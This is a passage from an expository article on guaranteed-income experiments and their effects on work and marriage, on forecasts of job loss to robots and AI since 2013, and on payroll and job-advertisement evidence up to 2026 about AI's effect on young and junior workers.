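| Mincome, Manitoba, 1975–78 | About 1,300 in the main sample | Low-income households | C$3,800–5,800 for a family of four | 35–75% |

In February 1970, while the House was considering Nixon's plan, officials published early results from New Jersey that showed no fall in work. The data covered less than two years and only some of the sites, and sceptical senators asked government auditors to check the results.

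The full results did show a fall. The economist Gary Burtless surveyed the four American experiments in *The Work Response to a Guaranteed Income* (1986), and Philip Robins had combined them in a slightly different way a year earlier. Their estimates of the change in yearly hours, compared with the control groups, are:

| | Burtless | Robins |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands | −119 hours (−7%) | −89 hours (−5%) |
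| Wives | −93 hours (−17%) | −117 hours (−21%) |
| Single mothers | −79 hours (−7%) | −123 hours (−13%) |

By Burtless's figures, husbands worked about three fewer full-time weeks a year. Wives cut fewer hours but a larger share of their work, because they averaged only about 550 paid hours a year to begin with. Few men quit working altogether. Much of the fall in men's hours came from those who lost a job and took longer to find another.

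Some families probably hid earnings to keep their payments, which would make the fall in work look larger than it was. Most also knew that the payments would stop after three or five years, which gave them a reason to keep a good job but also a reason to take time off while the payments made up for part of their lost wages. Because the participants were scattered among many other workers, the experiments could not show whether employers would pay less if everyone had a guaranteed income, a question on which Polanyi and his critics had disagreed.

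Price and Song's *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2016) followed the Seattle and Denver families through government records for four decades. After the experiment ended, adults who had received the payments earned an average of $1,800 a year less than the control group. Most of the gap appeared between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests earlier retirement. The study found no significant effects on the recipients' children.

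### The divorce finding

A finding about marriage did the most political damage. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that couples who received payments in the Seattle and Denver experiment separated more often than those in the control group. Later reports put the increase at around 50 per cent for Black and white couples. Supporters had expected the opposite, because in many places the old welfare rules paid a mother only if the father had left. Moynihan, by then a senator, said publicly that he had been wrong about a guaranteed income. President Jimmy Carter's welfare reform, which also extended support to two-parent families, failed in Congress around the same time.

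The finding did not hold up well. Many couples in the experiment had also been offered job counselling or subsidised training. In *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*, Cain and Wissoker separated these couples from those who got only the negative income tax. They also used data from the whole experiment and allowed for couples who dropped out or got back together. They concluded that the payment alone had no practically or statistically significant effect on break-ups.

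Hannan and Tuma defended their original result, and dividing the sample does make a modest effect harder to detect. But the reanalysis addressed the more useful question, since a national negative income tax would not include the experiment's training scheme. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* (1986), from a conference held with the Brookings Institution, also found no reliable support for a large increase in break-ups. Congress had lost interest in a negative income tax long before the book appeared.

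### Mincome

The main Mincome sample was in Winnipeg, and the work reductions there were smaller than in the United States. The economists Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson estimated them at about 1 per cent for husbands, 3 per cent for wives and 5 per cent for unmarried women. Governments had let the money run out before anyone analysed the results, and the records went into storage in about 1,800 boxes.

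Mincome also included a whole town, Dauphin, where any household with a low enough income could claim, so researchers could see what happens when people's neighbours and workmates are eligible too. Decades later, the sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner found that the share of people in work or looking for it fell by about 11 percentage points in Dauphin compared with similar people elsewhere in Manitoba. They attributed nearly a third of this fall to living in a town where others could claim as well, an effect that scattered samples miss. But because there was only one such town, anything else that happened in Dauphin in those years could have affected the result.

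The economist Evelyn Forget compared the health records of Dauphin's residents with those of similar people elsewhere in the province. Hospital admissions fell by 8.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, mainly for accidents, injuries and mental health problems. Only about a third of Dauphin's families ever received a payment. Forget suggested that the rest may have benefited from knowing the money would be there if a harvest failed or a job ended.

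## Forecasts of job loss to robots and AI since 2013

In the 1960s people argued about whether total unemployment would rise, but since 2013 forecasters have mostly estimated the share of existing jobs that machines could do. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, who later wrote *The Technology Trap*, and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, report that the study had more than 4,100 academic citations by August 2019. By then, other researchers had used its results to predict job losses in countries from Finland to South Africa.

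### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) begins with a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills in 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged whether the latest computer-controlled equipment could do every task in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They chose only occupations whose answer they felt sure of, and labelled 37 "yes" and 33 "no".

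They then listed three things that computers did badly: handling awkward objects in cluttered places, being creative, and dealing with people. They represented these weaknesses with nine traits from the database, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The database rates how much of each trait a job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb needs a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium level, and open-heart surgery a high level.

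Next they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on the 70 occupations. It learned which levels of the nine traits went with a "yes" and gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of automation between 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7. High-risk occupations made up 47 per cent of US employment, medium-risk occupations 19 per cent and low-risk occupations 33 per cent.

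The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. The average score was 0.894, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This shows that the labels followed a pattern in the nine traits, but not that they were right. If the researchers had wrongly marked every clerical job as automatable, the classifier could have learned that mistake and scored just as well.

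Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs in the 47 per cent were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the cost of machines, regulation and any new jobs, and said they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-risk jobs going "relatively soon", so they are partly responsible for readers taking the number as a forecast of unemployment.

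### Problems with the estimate

The share of jobs counted as high-risk depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, an occupation with a million workers adds a million jobs to the total if its probability is 0.71 and none if it is 0.69. Nothing in the method favours 0.7 over other cut-offs. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share and got 64 per cent at 0.5, 48 per cent at 0.7, 31 per cent at 0.9 and 17 per cent at 0.95.

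Coelli and Borland also doubted how the Oxford group had labelled jobs. The group had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. Coelli and Borland argued that computers could not interpret an organisation's accounts. That objection is weaker now that language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, can read and interpret financial records. Another of their objections still holds. The group assumed that the necessary data would be available, but collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

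Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet in their results, occupations that need more of it have higher average probabilities of automation. They also found that most occupations had a probability near 0 or near 1, and inferred that automation would come in two waves with a pause between them. Coelli and Borland think the gap between these groups probably comes from the type of classifier and the nearly even split between "yes" and "no" labels, in which case it isn't evidence of a pause.

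Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9 per cent in the others. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put in the high-risk group, nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million. Economists could already predict which jobs would grow slowly in a simpler way, by asking whether the work was routine and whether it was mental or manual. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these traits, Frey and Osborne's probabilities added no useful information.

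Changes in job numbers over five years are a fair test of which jobs were more at risk, but only weak evidence on whether the 47 per cent estimate was right. Population growth and rising incomes can add jobs in an occupation even while machines take over some of its tasks, and the estimate was for "a decade or two".

By 2023 it was easier to see that the forecast had been wrong in both directions. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had rated journalists, software engineers, scientists and art directors as low-risk because creative work seemed out of reach for computers. Chatbots and image generators then began to do parts of all these jobs. Lorry drivers, whom Frey and Osborne had expected to be among the first to lose their jobs, still had them, and driverless vehicles worked mainly in places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. Driverless taxis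 have since begun carrying passengers in several American cities.

In the same article they guessed that language models might already be close to their limits, because developers were running short of training data and money. Progress since 2023 has proved that wrong. They expected work that depends on trust and meeting people in person to stay with humans longer than telemarketing or call-centre work.

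### How the same probabilities produced 9 per cent

Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used an international survey in which workers reported what they did in their jobs. They matched each American worker in the survey to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, estimated how the probability varied with the worker's tasks, education and other characteristics, and used this relationship to predict a probability for each worker. Only 9 per cent of American workers had a predicted probability of 70 per cent or higher. The average share across 21 countries was also 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

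Two of their examples show why the number fell so far. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation and shop assistants 92 per cent, so every worker in both occupations counted as high-risk. But only 24 per cent of the clerks and 4 per cent of the shop assistants did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Suppose that such contact protects a job completely, and take 100 workers from each occupation:

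| | High-risk if the whole occupation counts | High-risk if only workers without such contact count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bookkeeping clerks | 100 | 24 |
| 100 shop assistants | 100 | 4 |
| Both groups | 200 | 28 |

The real calculation used many tasks at once and had no rule that a single task protects a job, but its effect was in the same direction.

Coelli and Borland doubted that differences between workers explain the gap. The survey sorted people into only 39 broad occupational groups, which mixed high-risk jobs with low-risk ones. If half the workers in a group are in jobs with a probability of 0.95 and half in jobs with 0.15, and the survey can't tell them apart, the best prediction for everyone is the average, 0.55. Nobody is then above the cut-off, although half should be. Some of the fall from 47 to 9 per cent may therefore come from cruder data.

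Arntz and colleagues also inherited any mistakes in the original 70 labels, because they started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

Frey and Osborne replied in 2023 that counting tasks misses the way automation usually works. Electric street lighting put lamplighters out of work without any robot that could carry a ladder and climb lamp-posts. A study in 1880 that asked how many of a lamplighter's tasks a machine could copy would have found the job safe. Similarly, a shop assistant's conversations with customers protect the job only while customers keep coming to the shop. This is a good argument against treating 9 per cent as an upper limit, but it doesn't support the 47 per cent estimate, which also came from asking whether machines could do a job's existing tasks.

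### Industrial robots as a check

Robots have been replacing factory workers for decades, so economists can measure their effect on employment rather than predict it. Robots are concentrated in a few industries, so some areas are much more exposed to them than others. Researchers estimate each area's exposure from its mix of industries. For example, if car makers across the country add ten robots per thousand workers, other industries add none, and 30 per cent of a town's workers make cars, the town's exposure is three robots per thousand workers. The researchers then compare employment in more and less exposed areas.

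*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applies this approach to the United States. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The areas later most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others before 1990, which makes it less likely that the losses came from a decline already under way.

In a region with a million people and 600,000 workers, one robot per thousand workers means 600 robots. If the share of people in work falls by 0.2 percentage points, the region loses 2,000 jobs, or about 3.3 per robot. MIT Sloan reports a loss of about six jobs per robot within the area that installs it. The national figure of 3.3 is smaller because goods made with robots are cheaper, which helps buyers in other areas. The total loss by the time of the study was about 400,000 jobs. By comparison, 47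 per cent of the jobs that Frey and Osborne studied is about 65 million. Robots are only one kind of automation, but the comparison shows that the number of jobs machines could do can far exceed the number they have taken.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots displaced manufacturing jobs in Germany but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. An earlier version, *German Robots* by Südekum, Dauth and colleagues, estimated that each robot displaced two manufacturing jobs. That came to roughly 275,000 jobs between 1994 and 2014, almost 23 per cent of the total decline in German manufacturing employment. Existing factory workers often moved to new tasks in the same plant and had more stable jobs as a result. Most of the burden fell on young people entering the labour market, as it did on people who might have become dockworkers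 on the American Pacific coast.

The two countries' results show that robots can displace workers to a similar extent but have different effects on total employment. To predict the total effect, a forecaster in 1994 would have needed to know both how many factory tasks robots would take over and how many service jobs would appear. However, both studies compared areas with each other, a method that can miss effects that reach the whole country equally.

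Robots have continued to spread, but most of the growth is in China. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number in use rose by 9 per cent in 2025 to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year:

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
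| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 | −8% |

If each robot installed in the United States in 2025 removed 3.3 jobs, the loss would be about 127,000 jobs, less than 0.1 per cent of US employment. The loss would be smaller to the extent that new robots replaced worn-out ones, and larger if the newest robots can do more than those of the 1990s and 2000s. The International Federation of Robotics expects 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029. Germany has 469 robots per 10,000 employees, three times the world average of 152 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

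The speed at which robots spread is a poor guide to how fast AI might affect office work. Someone has to build each robot, pay for it and fit it into a production line, but a firm can give an AI program to thousands of employees within days. Rearranging the work around the program takes longer, and forecasters disagree about how much longer.

### AI exposure scores

Since 2023 most estimates have used AI exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for. The best-known score comes from Eloundou and other researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) explains how it works and tests how much it depends on the researchers' choices.

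Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in each occupation by whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. Later researchers mostly use the ratings that GPT-4 supplied. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could directly save that much time, a half if the saving would need extra software or the ability to understand images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

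Suppose an insurance clerk spends 30 per cent of the week on tasks that score 1, 50 per cent on tasks that need extra software and 20 per cent on tasks that AI can't speed up. If tasks that need extra software get half credit, the clerk's exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55. It would be 0.3 if researchers gave no credit for software that nobody had built yet, and 0.8 if they gave full credit. A researcher who calls an occupation "exposed" when its score is above 0.5 would therefore count every insurance clerk under half or full credit, and none under no credit.

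Mouchel and colleagues calculated how this choice affects the national total. They also had seven newer AI models rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation again, and gave the models recent news and research about AI and facts about each workplace. The last column below shows the new ratings after they were adjusted to fit how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or vision | GPT-4 ratings of 2023 | New ratings | New ratings fitted to Claude use |
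|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With the same GPT-4 ratings, the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, depending on a single weight. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine this weight, because it expresses how much a future possibility should count today. A government might reasonably choose a low weight when planning for the next year and a high one when planning university courses.

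The new ratings also changed some occupations' scores substantially. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 in the version fitted to Claude use. The seven models put 39.0 million workers above 0.5, but the same models put 69.0 million above it when they were not given the news, research and workplace facts or told to break each task into steps.

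Other researchers measure what people do with AI. Anthropic's measure, by Massenkoff and McCrory, sorts conversations with Claude, and requests sent to it by other software, into occupational tasks. A task counts only if it has at least 100 recorded uses and scored at least a half in GPT-4's 2023 rating. A task that GPT-4 wrongly rated as out of reach therefore can't count, however often people now use Claude for it. Only 7.6 per cent of the tasks in the comparison by Mouchel and colleagues count.

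A zero on this measure is also hard to interpret, because lawyers may use specialist legal software and other people use other companies' chatbots. When Mouchel and colleagues fitted their ratings to Claude use, the many zeros favoured the most cautious of their seven models, which received half the weight. Usage data show that people already use AI for some tasks, but set only a lower limit on what AI could do.

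The scores agree better on the order of occupations than on the number of exposed workers. When tasks that need extra software get the usual half credit, the ranking from the fitted ratings and the ranking from 2023 have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation drops to 0.54 if those tasks get no credit. The finding that better-paid workers are more exposed is also fairly robust. On the 2023 ratings, the best-paid fifth of workers have an average score of 0.498 and the worst-paid fifth 0.177. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, had found low-paid jobs most at risk.

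None of these scores predicts unemployment. If a task takes half the time, a firm might halve its staff, serve more customers with the same staff, or do better work, and the score would be the same in all three cases.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

Many of the headline figures are based on exposure scores. According to the NZ Herald, such studies estimate how much work technology could take over if the cost of the tools didn't matter. In March 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs. If AI can do a quarter of the work of each of four accountants, that adds one full-time job to the total, even if all four keep their posts.

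The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) compares this with estimates for Latin America by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, which found that 26 to 38 per cent of jobs were exposed to generative AI but only 2 to 5 per cent were at serious risk of automation. Another 8 to 14 per cent could become more productive. The share of jobs counted as exposed depends heavily on the cut-off. In a study of Chile, Mexico and Peru, about three-quarters of jobs had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to AI, but only 6 to 20 per cent had at least two-fifths exposed.

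Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026). Germany has about 46 million people in work, so the losses would total less than 2 per cent of jobs and average about 53,000 a year. Mureithi points out that workers may lack the skills for the new jobs. People who lose jobs in banking and insurance, two of the industries that expect the most disruption, may not be the ones who get them.

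In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In a June 2026 essay, reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he wrote that AI could cause "much larger disruptions to the labor market than previous technologies", and possibly longer-lasting ones.

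Here are the main figures side by side:

| Forecaster | Date | Period | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | "Perhaps a decade or two" | 47% of US jobs at high risk | Expert labels and a classifier |
| Arntz and colleagues | 2016 | None | 9% of US jobs at high risk | The 2013 probabilities and a survey of workers |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | None in the headline figure | Work equal to 300 million full-time jobs | Tasks that AI could do |
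| International Monetary Fund | 2024 | None | About 40% of jobs worldwide exposed | Exposure scores |
| ILO and World Bank | 2024 | None | 2–5% of Latin American jobs at serious risk | Exposure scores |
| Amodei | May 2025 | One to five years | Half of entry-level office jobs | Personal judgement of AI progress |
| Nahles | November 2026 | 15 years | 800,000 German jobs lost, a similar number created | Estimate of losses and gains |

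Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. AI could affect 40 per cent of the world's jobs and still eliminate only a few per cent of them. Amodei and Nahles do disagree, because both predict job losses by some date. Amodei's forecast is about young office workers over a few years, and Nahles's is about a whole economy over fifteen years, but unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent would be hard to reconcile with losses of 53,000 jobs a year in a country as large as Germany.

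Amodei's forecast has the advantage that people will be able to check it by 2030. As the head of an AI company, he sees new systems before the public does, which gives him good evidence of what AI can do. It gives him much less evidence of how quickly insurers or law firms will reorganise, or whether they will stop hiring juniors when they do. He also has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful. Axios expected critics to call his warnings a marketing ploy, though a company selling software to employers also takes a risk by telling the public that the software will destroy jobs.

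### Models without a date

Economists use models to work out what would happen to wages and jobs if AI had certain abilities. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work, and in his model labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. Turning the model into a forecast would require estimates of when AI will be able to do all that work and how much computing each hour of it would take.

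The results of such models can depend on a single assumption. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI in a Latin American economy where about half of workers have informal jobs, outside the tax system and legal protection. When AI is a close substitute for formal workers, the price cut reduces demand for them and more people work informally. When AI makes formal workers more useful, it raises formal employment and wages. The researchers choose how easily firms can swap workers for AI before they run the model, so its results can't show which case is true.

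One piece of evidence for the hopeful case is that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 15 per cent on average, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. But that assistant made suggestions to a person who still handled the conversation. An AI agent that settles the complaint itself would be a much closer substitute for the worker, so the right assumption about how easily AI can replace workers may change as AI improves.

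### The sceptics and their critics

Michael Handel, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022, collected the occupations that books and articles on automation most often said would disappear. He followed their employment from 1999 and compared it with the bureau's projections to 2029. He found little sign that job losses in these occupations were speeding up, or that employment trends had changed once the new AI and robots arrived.

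Handel gives several reasons why forecasts tend to exaggerate job losses. Cheaper products can increase sales, and a growing population needs more of most things. Employers often give workers new duties when a machine takes over old ones. Firms can also reduce their staff gradually by not replacing people who leave. Jobs with the same title can also vary a lot. Writers on driverless lorries often mention three million American drivers, but only 1.7 million drive heavy lorries, and some of those drive cement mixers around town rather than travelling on motorways.

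Frey and Osborne object that forecasts like the bureau's assume past hiring patterns will continue, and so can't allow for a technological breakthrough. That is now a serious problem for Handel's evidence, because his employment figures stop in 2018, before chatbots could write a usable report or computer program. His figures are strong evidence against claims in the 2010s that mass job loss had already begun. They provide little evidence about the effects of AI agents, which recent figures on hiring and payrolls are more likely to show.

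He recognises that his point about extra demand has a limit. If online shopping stopped growing, for example, automating warehouses further would reduce the number of jobs there, as automation did in the industries that Bessen studied. A sceptic therefore needs some reason to expect demand for legal advice, accounts or software to keep growing as fast as AI makes them cheaper.

Handel's argument about new duties depends on people being better than machines at the new work. Once a computer does a bank clerk's sums, the clerk could spend more time advising customers. If an AI system can also give the advice, the employer has less reason to move the clerk to that work, and the clerk's job then depends on whether customers will pay extra to talk to a person.

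Predictions about AI itself have often been wrong. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Frey and Osborne quoted this in 2013 as a warning about forecasting, but they also underestimated how soon computers would write essays and software.

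## What employment data show about AI up to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Employment records from the more than three years since then show no mass loss of jobs, but they do show large American firms hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls covering more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to look for groups of workers that AI might affect first, as gas in a mine affected canaries before miners. The three Stanford economists published a first version in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026.

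The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists ranked occupations by AI exposure, mostly with the scores built from GPT-4's ratings of tasks, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms changed as follows:

| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
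| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

The first two rows are the evidence against widespread job loss. For the youngest workers, the economists calculate how far employment in exposed jobs falls short of where it would be if it had "kept pace" with employment in less exposed jobs. Suppose the firms had started with 100 people aged 22 to 25 in each kind of job. They would now have 89 in the more exposed jobs and 110 in the less exposed ones. The first group is 21 people short of 110, a shortfall of 19 per cent. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. (The 13 per cent that made headlines that year came from a different method, which adjusted for changes at each firm.)

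The 19 per cent shortfall is a gap between young people's employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI, not the share of young people out of work. Someone who can't find a job as a programmer and goes to work in a warehouse lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second, so the gap counts that person twice. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent, although it grew in every older age group.

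Firms reduced the number of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, workers of all ages have been less likely to change jobs or lose them. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas a wave of layoffs would have increased them. A firm can shrink this age group without dismissing anybody, because workers leave it when they turn 26.

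The way people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common than average, which puts them above roughly five in six others, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. The effect shrank steadily with age. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly worked with the model.

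Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, and much worse at what people learn on the job. In their data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, as this would predict, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

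Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI, whereas handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. Salaries may be slow to adjust. The payroll figures also leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up more of the pay in the best-paid exposed jobs.

### How much of the gap AI explains

By the time ChatGPT appeared, interest rates had been rising since March 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work had spread. To check whether such changes could explain the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one rival explanation at a time. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the two groups for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, for firms they could follow from 2018 and for the larger set they could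 follow from 2021.

| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, because the jobs hurt most by rising rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is crude. It relies on rate changes before 2020 and, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen point out in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), does not distinguish young workers from old.

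Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the fall. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result, but the pandemic hiring boom went well beyond technology. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to its starting level by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting their over-hiring, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

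The timing of the 17-point decline is less certain. When the economists allow for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. They accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A later start fits better with AI as the cause, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within months of its release. But these firm-level estimates also changed when the economists processed the data differently.

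Researchers still disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. A 2026 study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, which used online career profiles and job advertisements, found that the link weakens considerably after accounting for remote work. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work makes only a small difference, and the gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later, so the two influences are hard to separate.

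Comparison with older workers helps test some of these explanations. If demand for an occupation had simply weakened, employers should have cut back on experienced staff too, and they didn't. The comparison doesn't rule out remote work or schooling disrupted by the pandemic, since both could hurt beginners most, or a general slowdown in hiring, which falls hardest on people who don't yet have a job. As evidence against a hiring slowdown, the economists found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

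Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, cutting it by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. One possible explanation is that something unrelated to AI, such as lost learning during the pandemic, made graduates less attractive to employers. Another is that AI is replacing the knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The economists therefore treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as the two ends of a range.

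Their last caveat is that the sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. They compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in the survey, which was within the survey's margin of error. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were close, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The two sources differed most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey.

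Government employment records also show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry, according to a 2026 Census Bureau paper. So the finding is fairly solid for young office workers, but the 19 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole economy. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they don't regard any single study, including their own, as definitive.

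### AI agents and job advertisements

In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) try to measure the effect of AI agents separately from that of AI in general. Few companies report how much they use agents, so the economists infer each company's exposure from its share price.

They start with OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI use. They measure use in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. They count tokens as agent use when a model ends its response by calling an outside tool, for instance to run code or search a database. By that definition, agents accounted for 8.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in September 2025 and 76.8 per cent a year later.

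They then use 26 weeks of share returns to estimate how each listed company's shares moved in weeks when agent use grew quickly, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market. A company scores high if its shares tend to beat the market in those weeks, and low if they tend to lag behind. The idea is that share prices combine what many investors know or guess about how agents will affect a company.

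The scores seem to reflect real differences between companies. In a typical six-month period, about 5.5 per cent of companies mentioned AI agents in the main parts of their official reports. Companies that scored one standard deviation above average were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to do so. They also mentioned agents more often in calls with investors.

The economists also compared the agent scores with 34.8 million online job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. A company with an agent score one standard deviation above average had 2.1 per cent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, and 3.2 per cent lower over nine. A similar score for general AI use did not predict growth in advertisements after accounting for the agent score.

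Investors might have been reacting to something else, such as a company's plans to shrink. To guard against this, the economists looked at a single event, the release of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's score three days before the release and followed its advertisements afterwards. Companies with high and low scores had shown similar trends before the release. Over the six months after it, a company with a score one standard deviation above average had 4.7 per cent lower growth in advertisements. When the economists also allowed for general AI exposure, the figure was about 4.1 per cent, or roughly 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006 for an average company.

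These are differences between companies, so they don't show that advertisements fell overall. Nine months after the release, the lowest-scoring quarter of companies were posting about 7 per cent more advertisements than before, and the highest-scoring quarter about 1 per cent fewer.

The decline spared senior posts. With the same allowance for general AI exposure, the estimates for different kinds of job over six months were:

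| Type of post | Change in growth of advertisements |
|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4% (not significant) |
| All other titles | −4.5% |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5% (not significant) |
| Under six years' experience | −4.9% |
| Junior titles | −5.0% |
| All titles except junior | −3.7% |

The last two rows cast some doubt on the idea that agents mainly replace beginners. Advertisements with junior titles fell a little more than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. About four in five advertisements were neither clearly junior nor clearly senior, and these fell too. Both the payroll study and the advertisements indicate that experienced people have been safer, but the advertisements suggest that workers over 25 are also under pressure.

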